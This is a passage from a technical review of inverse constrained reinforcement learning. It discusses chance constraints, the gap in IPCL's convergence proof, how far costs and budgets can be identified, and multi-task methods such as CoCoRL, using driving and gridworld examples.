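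The agents in the thesis also choose actions from the current state alone, without a running total of their costs, so they couldn't copy a demonstrator who drives fast on Monday and compensates by driving slowly on Tuesday.

Computing the cost step raises a further problem. A small change in a cost rarely moves a trajectory across the limit, so the share over the limit usually doesn't respond at all, and gradient methods have nothing to follow. Gaurav therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether C ≤ β with a smooth curve:

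h(C) = ½ − ½ (C − β) / √((C − β)² + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. Far below the limit h is close to 1, at the limit it is ½, and far above it is close to 0. With ε = 0.01, for example, a trajectory 0.1 over the limit scores 0.15 and one that is 1 over scores 0.002.

Gaurav prefers this curve to the more familiar logistic curve because it flattens out more slowly. At a distance of 1 from the limit, its slope is still about 0.005, while a logistic curve equally steep at the limit has a slope of about 0.00000004, which is too small to learn from.

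The policy step doesn't need the smoothing. Mestres and colleagues' gradient formula works for any bounded function of a trajectory, including one with a yes-or-no value. It makes the actions in good trajectories more probable and doesn't require a derivative of the cost. Gaurav's formula has a smoothed version of this term, plus a second term for the policy's effect on the trajectory's cost. A given trajectory has the same cost whichever policy produced it, so the second term seems to count the policy's effect twice. This term is tiny except near the limit, and may have done little harm.

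### A gap in the convergence proof

Gaurav's theorem for IPCL says that, if the number of possible policies is finite, the last policy added to Π generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. The proof assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The last policy satisfies the final constraint, so at least one policy in Π exceeds the limit with probability at most 1 − δ. To contradict this, the proof needs a cost function that the cost step could have chosen and that puts every policy in Π over the limit more often. It picks the same cost for every action in every state:

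c(s, a) = (β + κ)(1 − γ), for some κ > 0

Over an endless trajectory these costs add up to β + κ, whatever the agent does. Every policy in Π therefore always exceeds the limit, as the proof requires, but so does the demonstrator. The cost step must choose a cost function under which the demonstrator stays within the limit with probability at least δ. Under this cost function that probability is zero, so the cost step could not have chosen it, and the proof's contradiction does not follow.

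The argument also proves too much. It doesn't use the assumption that the last policy differs from the demonstrator's, so if it were valid, it would also show that the method can't end with the demonstrator's policy.

The proof for expected costs avoided this problem by using a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the demonstrator's expected cost equals the budget. This doesn't work for a limit on how often the budget is exceeded, because a policy can earn more reward on average and still have fewer trajectories whose total reward is above a given value.

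Two extra assumptions would repair the proof. The demonstrator's policy must be optimal under some true cost function with the supplied β and δ, and no other policy can have the same expected reward. Until the method finds the demonstrator's policy, every policy in Π has a higher expected reward than the demonstrator's, because the policy step chose it when both were permitted. Each policy in Π must therefore violate the true constraint, or the demonstrator's policy would not be optimal. The cost step can then rule out all of Π by choosing the true cost function, so the method keeps finding new policies until it reaches the demonstrator's.

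The theorem is false without these assumptions. Entering δ as 0.8 for the driver violates the first assumption, and the method never finds that driver's policy. The demonstrator who splits days evenly between two equally rewarding roads violates the second, and IPCL can get stuck when δ = 0.5, just as the fixed-budget method does.

Even the repaired proof covers only the exact procedure. The practical algorithm again uses a weighted mixture of policies, and now also smooths the probabilities. Nobody has shown that the practical algorithm converges, or that either version finds the true costs.

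### Results on four tasks

Gaurav compares IPCL with the fixed-budget method at the converted budget β(1 − δ). The limits were 0.99 for the gridworld, 20 for CartPole, and 15 for the two robots. The demonstrators had learned under the same β and δ that the methods received. The table gives averages over five runs and standard deviations for the last two columns. "Share within limit" is the probability that the learned policy meets the limit, measured with the learned costs.

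| Task | Method | Cost error | Behaviour dissimilarity | Share within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld (δ = 0.6) | Converted budget | 0.08 | 1.24 ± 0.88 | 0.86 ± 0.28 |
| | IPCL | 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| CartPole (δ = 0.7) | Converted budget | 0.33 | 4.86 ± 2.73 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| | IPCL | 0.17 | 3.10 ± 0.99 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Ant (δ = 0.7) | Converted budget | 0.02 | 3.67 ± 0.91 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
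| | IPCL | 0.13 | 2.75 ± 0.51 | 0.72 ± 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah (δ = 0.5) | Converted budget | 0.16 | 7.33 ± 5.46 | 0.72 ± 0.37 |
| | IPCL | 0.08 | 6.62 ± 1.85 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

IPCL matched the demonstrators' behaviour better on all four tasks and found more accurate costs on three, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the two methods used different algorithms for the policy step on CartPole and the robots, and IPCL had two or three times as many rounds on CartPole and Ant.

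The last column shows how conservative the conversion is. On CartPole, the converted budget kept 95% of trajectories within the limit when 70% would have been enough, while IPCL was close to the target. According to the thesis, both methods always satisfied the constraint, but this can only be true of the averages. For Ant, an average of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.32 means that some runs fell below 0.7.

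These shares are also not direct evidence about the true limit, because a learned cost function that is too lenient would make a high share easy to reach.

Gaurav also varied δ in a separate CartPole test, using values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The learned costs changed, but the agents' behaviour stayed similar to the demonstrator's at every value. The cost function seems to have more room to compensate for a wrong δ in a longer task than in the example of the two roads, so an analyst could not identify the right value from a good fit. On the HighD traffic recordings, a δ of 0.9 produced a high-cost region that did not overlap the recorded driving at all, much as a hard constraint would, while a δ of 0.5 produced one that did overlap it.

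### Constraining the worst trajectories

A chance constraint does not depend on how far a trajectory goes over the limit. *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) presents UAICRL, a method that can take this into account. It estimates the whole distribution of cumulative cost and limits a risk measure computed from it, usually the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst share of trajectories. For the worst 20% of trips, the CVaR is 2 for the first van and 10 for the second.

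A limit on CVaR also falls between the two constraints in Gaurav's theorem. If the expected cost is at most β(1 − δ) and no costs are negative, the worst 1 − δ of trajectories cost at most β on average. If that average is at most β, no more than a share 1 − δ of trajectories can cost more than β. Limiting CVaR to β therefore guarantees the chance constraint and is never stricter than the converted budget. For example, if every trajectory costs 0.9 and β = 0.99, the CVaR limit is met but the converted budget is exceeded.

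UAICRL takes demonstrations, a reward, a cost limit, and a risk measure with its level. Its policy step maximises reward plus causal entropy while keeping the cost, as assessed by the risk measure, within the limit. Its cost step lowers the cost of what the demonstrators do and raises the cost of what the learner does. It uses extra generated trajectories to improve predictions for unfamiliar situations. Xu and Liu set the limit at 0.00000001, so in practice they were looking for constraints that the demonstrators never break. The risk level varied, with three of the five robots using 0.95. By the paper's definition, that setting averages the worst 95% of trajectories, which is almost the plain average.

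In gridworlds where 1% of moves were random, UAICRL broke the constraints in 13%, 9% and 34% of trajectories on three maps, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best other method on each map. On five robots with noisy movements, UAICRL always earned the most reward before a violation, but its violation rate ranged from zero on the walker, where every method's rate was zero, to 86% on the swimmer.

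It did much worse in Gaurav's comparison. Its cost errors ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 and were higher than IPCL's on all four tasks. It met the required share only on CartPole, where it kept every trajectory within the learned limit but had its largest cost error, 0.59. Meeting the required share is therefore weak evidence that the learned constraint is close to the true one.

However, the test didn't suit UAICRL. Gaurav ran it with value at risk, which amounts to a chance constraint, and Xu and Liu say they had not studied that measure. UAICRL's cost step also treats everything in the demonstrations as allowed, but these demonstrators could exceed the limit on 30% to 50% of their trajectories.

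## What one task reveals about the budget and the scale of the cost

All the methods so far require the analyst to supply an input, such as a budget, a temperature, a prior or a probability δ, and more data might not remove that need. Suppose an analyst knows the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount, and has unlimited recordings of one demonstrator doing one task. The analyst then knows how often the demonstrator takes each action. The remaining question is which pairs of cost function and budget would make that behaviour optimal. In 2025, Gaurav wrote that almost no work had studied this question in a principled way for constraints, although it is well studied for rewards.

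There are usually many such pairs. The table lists four ways to turn one into another.

| Change to the cost c | New budget |
|---|---|
| Multiply it by k > 0 | kβ |
| Add k to every cost | β + k/(1 − γ) |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state | β − E[Φ(s₀)] |
| Add m times the reward, m > 0 | β + m times the demonstrator's expected reward |

### Three changes that permit the same policies

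The first three changes have no effect on which policies the constraint permits. Gaurav describes the first and third.

Multiplying every cost by a positive k multiplies every policy's expected cost by k, so J_c(π) ≤ β holds exactly when k J_c(π) ≤ kβ does. This changes only the unit of cost, like converting a price from pounds to pence.

Adding k to the cost of every step adds k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ) to the discounted total of any endless trajectory. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step raises every total by 1, and raising the budget by 1 cancels it. If all trajectories last T steps and there is no discounting, the budget must rise by kT. If some end early, no single budget increase works for all of them, because an extra 0.1 per step adds 5 to the total of a 50-step trajectory but only 0.6 to that of a 6-step one.

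A shift can give a soft constraint a budget of zero. Subtracting 0.3 from both costs in the two-road example gives the fast road a cost of 0.7, the slow road a cost of −0.3, and the constraint a budget of zero, but the driver may still take the fast road on 30% of days.

The third change is called potential shaping. Along a trajectory, the added terms are

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

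Everything after the first term cancels, provided Φ is zero at the end if the task ends. Every total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the expected cost of every policy changes by −E[Φ(s₀)]. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) everywhere.

Shaping changes when a cost occurs. Suppose the driver chooses a road at a junction and then drives along it. One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to choosing the fast road. Another assigns no cost at the junction and a cost of 1/γ to driving along the fast road one step later. The discounted totals are equal, so the same budget permits the same policies, but a map of the costs would highlight the junction in the first case and the road in the second.

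Suppose every state is reachable and the budget lies strictly between the lowest and highest expected costs a policy can have. Then positive scaling and shaping are the only changes that leave the set of permitted policies unchanged. The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and the constraint cuts it along a plane. Two formulas for the same cut can differ only by a positive factor and by added multiples of the balance conditions, and adding those multiples is the same as shaping.

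A hard constraint reveals much less about the costs. With a budget of zero and no negative costs, the plane only touches the edge of the solid, so a forbidden square can cost 1 or 100 without changing the ban. A positive budget makes relative costs matter, because it allows only half as many visits to a square that costs 2 as to one that costs 1.

### Mixing the reward into the cost

The fourth change alters which policies the constraint permits, but it leaves the demonstrator's policy π_E optimal. Suppose π_E is optimal for cost c and budget β, and uses the whole budget. If we replace the cost with c + mr and the budget with β + m J_r(π_E), π_E uses exactly the new budget.

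Suppose that another policy π earned more and stayed within the new budget. Then J_c(π) + m J_r(π) ≤ β + m J_r(π_E), which rearranges to

J_c(π) ≤ β − m (J_r(π) − J_r(π_E)) < β

So π was within the old budget as well and earned more there, which contradicts the assumption that π_E was optimal.

With only two roads, this change amounts to rescaling the cost and adding a constant. That is no longer true if there is also a middle road with reward 8 and cost 1, which is as harmful as the fast road but slower. The driver never takes it and still takes the fast road on 30% of days and the slow road on 70%. Adding the reward to the cost (m = 1) gives the fast, middle and slow roads costs of 11, 9 and 6, and raises the budget to 7.5. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 5 turns these into costs of 1, 0.6 and 0 with a budget of 0.3. The middle road now appears much less harmful than the fast one, yet the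 driver's behaviour is still optimal. With m = 10, the middle road's rescaled cost is 0.51.

As m grows, that cost approaches 0.5 and the cost function becomes the reward, up to scale and a constant. The constraint is then the same cap on earned reward that appears in the convergence proof for the fixed-budget method, and this cap explains any demonstrator's behavior.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal when the constraints are known. The same optimality condition gives all the costs when the reward is known. For a demonstrator who does not choose at random and whose budget limits behaviour, they are the functions that satisfy

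λc(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + g(s, a)

for some λ > 0, any Φ, and any g that is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and at least zero for the others. In the three-road example, λ is 4, the shaping term is −6, and g is 2 for the middle road.

This result is rather discouraging. For actions the demonstrator takes, every possible cost function is just the reward, rescaled and shaped. For other actions, the demonstrations give only a lower limit on the cost, which here is 0.5 for the middle road. The formula does not include the 30% because how often the driver takes each road affects only the budget.

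Methods therefore need a rule for choosing among explanations. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, inverse constrained reinforcement learning searches for the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. This rule is sensible, but a real demonstrator's constraints may not be minimal.

### What a known temperature adds

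A demonstrator who chooses with some randomness reveals more, because even unattractive actions occur now and then, and their frequencies carry information. Suppose the demonstrator maximises reward plus η times the causal entropy, within a budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is equivalent to an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc for the right λ. The softmax policy then gives η log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and substituting the formula for Q gives

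λc(s, a) = r(s, a) − η log π(a | s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

If the analyst knows η, V is the only unknown on the right. V can be any function of the state, because the formula then yields a cost function that produces the observed policy. The last two terms are therefore a shaping term, and λc is known up to shaping. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly concludes that demonstrations determine rewards only up to an arbitrary value function.

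A known temperature also rules out mixing in the reward. If the cost becomes c + mr and the penalty weight becomes λ/(1 + λm), the agent's adjusted reward is

r − λ(c + mr)/(1 + λm) = (r − λc)/(1 + λm)

All differences in value shrink by the factor 1 + λm. At the same temperature, the agent would choose more randomly than the demonstrator did, so we could use the recordings to rule this explanation out. But if the temperature is unknown, dividing it by 1 + λm reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, and we can no longer rule the explanation out.

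Suppose the driver has a temperature of 1 and a penalty weight of 4.85, and the fast and middle roads both have a cost of 1. This driver takes the fast road on 28.8% of days, the middle road on 3.9% and the slow road on 67.3%. The table shows what an analyst would infer from these shares at different assumed temperatures, with the fast road's cost set to 1 and the slow road's to 0.

| Assumed η | Penalty weight λ | Cost of the middle road | Budget, if active |
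|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 4.42 | 0.77 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 1.00 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 5.69 | 1.35 | 0.341 |

Every row fits the recordings perfectly. The budget hardly changes from row to row, because the driver seldom takes the middle road, but the analyst can't tell whether that road is half as harmful as the fast one or a third more harmful. Knowing one more cost would settle which row is right. For example, if the analyst knew that the fast and middle roads were equally harmful, only a temperature of 1 would fit.

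That trick works more generally. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of a few known features, and no weighted sum of those features is a shaping term unless it is zero everywhere. Two candidates for λc at the same temperature can differ only by shaping, so they must be identical. If the reward also can't be written as a weighted sum of the cost features plus a shaping term, the demonstrations determine the temperature as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a similar condition for identifying rewards, which they note is easy to check when the transition probabilities are known. This approach requires choosing the right features first.

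For one task and a positive temperature, an active budget is indistinguishable from a fixed penalty, even if the temperature is known. A driver with no budget but a fixed penalty of 4.85 units of reward per harmful trip would behave exactly like the driver with a budget.

An active constraint can hide the size of the reward, too. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent at temperature 1 chooses between rewards of 0 and 2. It would choose the reward of 2 88% of the time, but a constraint limits it to 75%. An analyst who ignored the constraint would infer a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. One who knew about it could infer only that the gap was at least 1.10. Constraint inference avoids this problem by assuming that the reward is known.

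### Recovering one side of a constraint or both

Inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field, studies how to find an optimisation problem for which an observed decision is optimal. A CMDP can be written as a linear programme, so inferring its constraint is an inverse optimisation problem. The cost function gives the coefficients on the left-hand side of the constraint, and the budget is the right-hand side.

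Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, report that the vast majority of papers on inferring constraints recover only the right-hand sides. Their own method recovers the left-hand side when the right is known. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) describes similar earlier work, including a method by Ghatrani and Ghate that infers unknown transition probabilities in a Markov decision process, which are also part of the left-hand side. No method could recover both sides without a convention or outside information about the units, so it makes sense to fix one.

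Fixing the right-hand side does not rule out a degenerate answer. For each constraint, Chan and Kaw's first method calculates how close the observed decision can come to the constraint's boundary if the coefficients change. It then picks the constraint with the smallest gap and sets the objective equal to that constraint's coefficients. If the gap is zero, the decision is optimal, because any improvement in the objective would break the constraint. This is the same degenerate answer as a cost equal to the reward, except that Chan and Kaw adjust the objective to match the constraint. They observe that an exact fit is always possible when the constraint's coefficients are unrestricted, so an exact fit alone is poor evidence that the constraint is real.

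Their second method starts from a prior estimate of the coefficients and changes it as little as possible to make the decision optimal. In the three-road example, with the other costs fixed, a safety engineer's estimate of 0.9 for the middle road already makes the decision optimal, so it would not change. An estimate of 0.4 would move to 0.5. The answer depends heavily on the engineer's estimate, but at least it is clear where the information comes from.

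The problem is much easier in the more common case, where the left-hand side of the constraint is known. Chan and Kaw cite electricity markets, where the organiser may infer limits on how much power a bidder can consume. Both sides of the constraint are in physical units, so the scale is fixed.

### When the average cost equals the budget

An active budget is easy to recover when the cost function is known. If λ is positive, complementary slackness gives β = J_c(π_E), so the budget equals the demonstrator's average cumulative cost. For example, if each hard braking has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the budget is the average number of hard brakings per trip (discounted if γ is below 1).

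An analyst can put the budget in definite units without knowing the full cost function. Suppose λc is known up to shaping, as it is when the temperature is known. Rescaling and shaping change every policy's expected cost in the same way, from J_c(π) to k J_c(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]. Only k and E[Φ(s₀)] are unknown, so knowing the expected costs of two policies is enough, as long as those costs differ. For the driver, it would be enough to know that always taking the slow road costs 0 and always taking the fast road costs 1, even if nobody knows when along the fast road the harm occurs.

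A single anchor usually isn't enough. If the analyst knows only that a fast trip costs 1, the slow road might cost 0 with a budget of 0.3, or 0.5 with a budget of 0.65. Assuming that the slow road is harmless provides the second anchor, and an analyst can easily do this without noticing.

People can also provide anchors by labelling trajectories. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a cost function from pairwise comparisons and from labels marking each trajectory as safe or unsafe. They set the budget to zero and allow negative costs, which loses no generality as long as a constant can be added to every cost. The labels provide the zero point, because a safe trajectory should have a total cost of at most zero and an unsafe one should have a total cost above zero.

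But Li and colleagues point out that labels and rankings don't determine the average. Suppose two trips are 1 unit under the limit and a third is 3 units over. The average is a third of a unit over the limit. If the third trip were only 1 unit over, the average would be a third of a unit under the limit. A consistent labeller would give the same ranking and labels in both cases, but only the second set of trips meets the constraint.

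Li and colleagues argue that the standard preference model tends to underestimate the average cost, because real costs often have a long upper tail. For example, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. They add a margin to the training loss, which pushes the estimated costs of unsafe trajectories further above zero. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail than training without the margin. This doesn't show that the estimated average is right, and the size of the margin is another number someone has to choose.

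### Slack budgets and fixed habits

When the budget is slack, the average cost is only a lower bound on the budget, as in the Bayesian calculation for the driver. In that case, we can also infer almost nothing about the cost function from the recordings, because any cost function that keeps the demonstrator within budget is consistent with them.

If the reward is known, we can check whether the budget is active. If the demonstrator earns as much as the best unconstrained policy, there is no evidence that the constraint limits anything. If a demonstrator who chooses optimally earns less, the budget must be active. A demonstrator who chooses randomly should instead be compared with the unconstrained softmax policy at the same temperature, so the check fails when the temperature is unknown.

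Equating an active budget with the average cost also assumes that the demonstrator can mix policies. Suppose a driver with a budget of 0.3 takes the same road every day. The fast road would cost 1, so the driver always takes the slow road and has an average cost of 0. The budget restricts the driver, but it isn't equal to the average cost. The analyst can conclude only that the budget is at least 0 and less than 1. This seems a realistic worry for people, who often follow habits instead of choosing at random each day.

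### Choosing the budget in advance

The fixed-budget method can fix β without loss of generality if the cost function is unrestricted. Adding (β₁ − β)(1 − γ) to every cost turns a constraint with budget β into an equivalent one with budget β₁. If costs can't be negative but have no upper limit, multiplying every cost by β₁/β has the same effect, provided both budgets are positive.

Fixing β at its correct value doesn't single out the true cost. With the true budget of 0.3, costs of 0.65 for the fast road and 0.15 for the slow one permit exactly the same policies as the true costs of 1 and 0. Gaurav acknowledges that some ambiguity remains after fixing β.

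A sigmoid output keeps every cost between 0 and 1, so the choice of budget becomes a real assumption. If the analyst sets the driver's budget to 0.6, the fast road's cost can't be doubled. An equivalent constraint still exists within the sigmoid's range, but it must give the slow road a cost too. The version with the largest gap between the two roads gives the fast road a cost of 1 and the slow road a cost of 0.43. With a budget of 0.9, the slow road's cost rises to 0.86. With a budget of 1 or more, no cost function in the range can exclude anything.

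An analyst who reads these costs as safety ratings would wrongly conclude that the slow road is dangerous, when the budget was simply too high. If trips can end early, adding a small cost to every step also penalises long trips, so there may be no equivalent constraint.

Gaurav and colleagues tested budgets of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on two 7-by-7 gridworlds. They expected larger budgets to increase the cost error and to give more of the grid a high cost, because a looser limit lets the agent visit more high-cost squares. They report that the learned cost maps, averaged over five training runs, confirm this, but they give no error figures for the two larger budgets.

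The true costs in these gridworlds are 0 or 1, so a budget of 5.99 is generous. An agent that can move diagonally needs only six moves to cross the grid corner to corner. The cost step could give nearly every square on such a path a cost of 1 and still keep the demonstrator within budget. The constraint might then act more like a limit on trip length than a list of places to avoid.

The paper doesn't specify whether the demonstrations were the same for all three budgets. If they were, the test shows that the supplied budget changes the inferred cost of identical behaviour. If each budget had its own demonstrations, some of the extra high-cost squares might reflect demonstrators who used a looser limit. Either way, the test doesn't show how to find the right budget without knowing the true costs.

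### Why a small cost error can mislead

These ambiguities affect how researchers should score a learned cost function. Constraint mean squared error penalises differences that have no effect on behaviour, including differences other than scale. The costs of 0.65 and 0.15 for the two roads have an error of 0.07, although they describe the same constraint as the true costs with the same budget. The reward-proportional costs of 0.42 and 0.25 are also equivalent in this example, but their error is 0.20.

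The opposite mistake is more worrying, because the measure can rank a dangerous cost function above a harmless one. Suppose ten squares of a 7-by-7 grid are forbidden, each with a cost of 1. Halving every cost and the budget leaves the same routes allowed, but produces an error of 0.05. A function that misses one forbidden square and is otherwise perfect has an error of only 0.02. If that square is on the shortest route to the goal, the agent may drive through it on every trip.

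*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests measuring a learned function's error according to its intended use. The paper studies rewards, but the idea also applies to costs. The analyst lists every candidate cost function that fits the data, defines a loss for the intended use, and picks the output whose worst loss over all the candidates is smallest. If that loss is too large, the data can't support the intended use, and the analyst needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

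For the driver with three roads and no randomness, any cost of at least 0.5 for the middle road fits. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to reproduce the driver's 30–70 split, because copying the split gives zero loss for every candidate cost. But any estimate of how harmful the middle road is has an unlimited worst-case error. Knowing that no road is more harmful than the fast one would narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1. The safest estimate would then be 0.75, with an error of at most 0.25.

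## What demonstrations of several tasks add

In a single task, an active budget and a fixed penalty can produce exactly the same behaviour, but a second task with different rewards can separate them. Suppose the driver with two roads starts a new job that doubles the rewards, to 20 for the fast road and 12 for the slow one. The costs and the temperature of 1 stay the same. A driver with a budget of 0.3 still takes the fast road on 30% of days, because the budget allows no more. For a driver with a fixed penalty of 4.85, the fast road is now better by 8 − 4.85 = 3.15, so this driver takes it on about 96% of days.

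The table gives the share of fast trips for several reward gaps.

| Extra reward of the fast road | Budget of 0.3 | Fixed penalty of 4.85 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 30% | 96% |

At a gap of −2, the budget has no effect, because even an unconstrained driver would take the fast road on only 12% of days. At the other gaps, the budget holds the share of fast-road days at 30%, and its penalty weight λ rises from 2.85 to 4.85 to 8.85. MESC-IRL learns a fixed penalty, so it would predict the values in the last column.

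The test needs very little data, because after the doubling a single slow trip is 17 times as probable for the driver with the budget as for the one with the penalty.

Demonstrations of several tasks help tell a fixed penalty from a budget only if the stakes really differ between tasks. If the analyst just measures rewards in units half the size, the rewards, the penalty and the temperature all double, and both the driver with a penalty and the driver with a budget behave as before. The budget must also apply to each job separately. Suppose instead that a driver who doesn't choose at random spends half of all days on each job and keeps fast trips to 30% of days across both. A fast trip gains 8 in the better-paid job and only 4 in the other, so the best plan is to drive fast on 60% of days in the better-paid job and never in the other. A fixed penalty of 8 would explain this equally well as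 long as the mix of jobs stayed the same.

### The form of the constraint but not its unit

Extra tasks also narrow down the cost function. In the example with a middle road, the driver never took it, so its cost could be anything from half the fast road's cost upwards. Suppose a new job pays 12 for the middle road and still pays 10 for the fast road and 6 for the slow one. The driver, choosing optimally, takes the middle road on 30% of days and the slow road on the rest. Thirty fast trips in 100 days used up the budget in the old job, and 30 middle trips use it up in the new one, so the two roads must cost the same. If the middle road had cost only 0.6, the driver would have taken it on half of all days.

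Each demonstrator with an active budget gives one point on the plane where expected cost equals the budget, and enough points determine the plane. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) conclude that the cost function is unique up to scale if there are as many demonstrators as state-action pairs and no demonstrator's occupancy measure is a mixture of the others'.

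The conclusion is slightly too strong. All occupancy measures have the same total, so adding a constant to every cost leaves the lemma's equations satisfied. With discounting and shared dynamics, so does any potential shaping. But the balance conditions reduce the number of tasks needed. If each demonstrator adds a new direction, enough tasks to match the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states will do. That is two tasks for the three roads, but still 147 for a 7-by-7 grid with four moves.

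The lemma also requires every demonstrator to take every action sometimes. Under an active budget, an exactly optimal demonstrator would do this only if the reward were effectively the same as the cost. The requirement is stricter than necessary, though. The driver doesn't use all three roads in either job, and the two jobs are still enough to answer the question.

Demonstrations of more tasks cannot determine the scale of the cost function, because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive constant leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged, whatever the rewards, transitions and starting states.

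### A safe set from unknown rewards

So far the analyst has known the reward in each task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method, CoCoRL, takes demonstrations from several policies that share one or more limits on expected cost. The costs, budgets and rewards can all be unknown, but each cost must be a weighted sum of known features.

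The method computes each demonstrator's average cumulative features, called feature expectations, and treats them as a point. It then forms the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of these points. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull meets the true limits. To see why, suppose a policy's point is the average of the demonstrators' points with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which are non-negative and sum to one. Each cost is linear in the features, so

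J_c(π) = w₁ J_c(π₁) + w₂ J_c(π₂) + … ≤ w₁β + w₂β + … = β

Each face of the hull is flat and corresponds to a linear inequality. The inequality's coefficients give a cost function, and its right-hand side gives a budget. An ordinary CMDP solver can then find the best policy inside the hull for a new reward.

Take three drivers with different preferences. One takes the fast road on 30% of days, one takes the middle road on 30% of days, and one always takes the slow road. With the shares of fast and middle trips as the features, the hull is a triangle. Two of its sides say that shares can't be negative, and the third is

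share of fast trips + share of middle trips ≤ 0.3

This is the true constraint, found without knowing any driver's reward. Doubling both sides of the constraint describes the same face, so the unit remains arbitrary.

CoCoRL suits soft constraints because it requires only that each demonstrator's *average* cost be within budget. One fast trip is therefore not evidence that the driver broke the rule, or that fast trips are always allowed. CoCoRL also doesn't require the demonstrators to be optimal.

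The hull can be much smaller than the true safe set. If two drivers take the fast road on 10% and 30% of days, the hull contains only shares from 10% to 30%, so it excludes a driver who never takes the fast road. The data don't show which road is harmful, so we can't infer from them that avoiding the fast road is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

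If the demonstrators are optimal, some policies outside the hull must be unsafe. Suppose one driver never takes the fast road, another takes it on 30% of days, and the second driver's reward differs between the two patterns. That reward must then rise with the share of fast trips, so 31% would have been better and must be unsafe. Since the hull shows that every share up to 30% is safe, the budget is exactly 0.3 fast trips per day. The argument fails if the second driver stops at 30% out of habit.

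### How much data the hull needs

A convergence theorem covers optimal demonstrators whose rewards are linear in the features and come from the same distribution as the rewards in new tasks. For a safe set with three corners, it guarantees that 244 demonstrators give at least a 95% chance of losing no reward in a new task. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. Another version of the theorem assumes that demonstrators choose safe policies at random, favouring better ones, but its proof treats a probability density as a probability. With enough demonstrators, the hull should still fill the safe set, but the number stated in the theorem is unreliable.

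The analyst must also estimate each demonstrator's average from recordings. With three drivers and a daily cost of 0 or 1, the analyst needs about 820 days from each driver, by a standard bound, to be 95% sure that no policy in the estimated hull is more than 0.05 over budget. Lindner and colleagues' formula for longer tasks often gives too few trajectories because its proof leaves out a square. With four features and γ = 0.99, the corrected bound requires 25 times as many trajectories as the printed one. A single trip from each of a thousand drivers would not be enough, because one trip gives little information about that driver's average.

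The 2024 experiments used simulated demonstrators. In 10-by-10 gridworlds with 20 goal cells and 10 restricted cells, four constraints limited how often the agent could visit the restricted cells. Across 100 random set-ups, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. It also stayed safe when the goals changed position, and when the agent's moves, which had gone wrong with probability 0.2, became reliable. None of the methods that learned a reward or a shared penalty was safe.

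The other test was a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The true budgets allowed speeding on 20% of steps, driving too close on 20%, leaving the road on 10% and collisions on 5%. In one experiment, the demonstrators turned left or right and the learner had to go straight. In another, the surrounding traffic changed from defensive to aggressive. CoCoRL was safe in both and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. Some of this safety came from a fallback that kept the car still before the intersection, with no reward, when the solver found no policy in the hull.

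The result depended heavily on the choice of features. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four kinds of bad event. If they had included the direction of travel, the hull would have ruled out going straight, because no demonstrator did. The analyst therefore has to know in advance which features could matter for safety.

### One cost function and a penalty weight for each task

A simpler idea is to learn one penalty that all tasks share. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* does this by splitting the reward into a simple part for each task and a shared "common-sense" part. It reports that the shared part became useful only when the learner trained on several tasks at once. But a shared penalty can't always represent a budget. Lindner and colleagues prove that, even with known rewards, there may be no single penalty that makes two demonstrators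 with the same constraints both optimal. In the example of the driver without randomness, the original job requires a penalty of 4 on the fast road, and the doubled job requires 8.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by learning one cost function with a separate λ for each task. The rewards are known, and the tasks share their dynamics. Their method alternates between solving a CMDP for every task and choosing a cost function that is high for the learners and low for the demonstrators. With one task, the cost function could forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. This is less likely with several tasks, because the demonstrators together visit more places.

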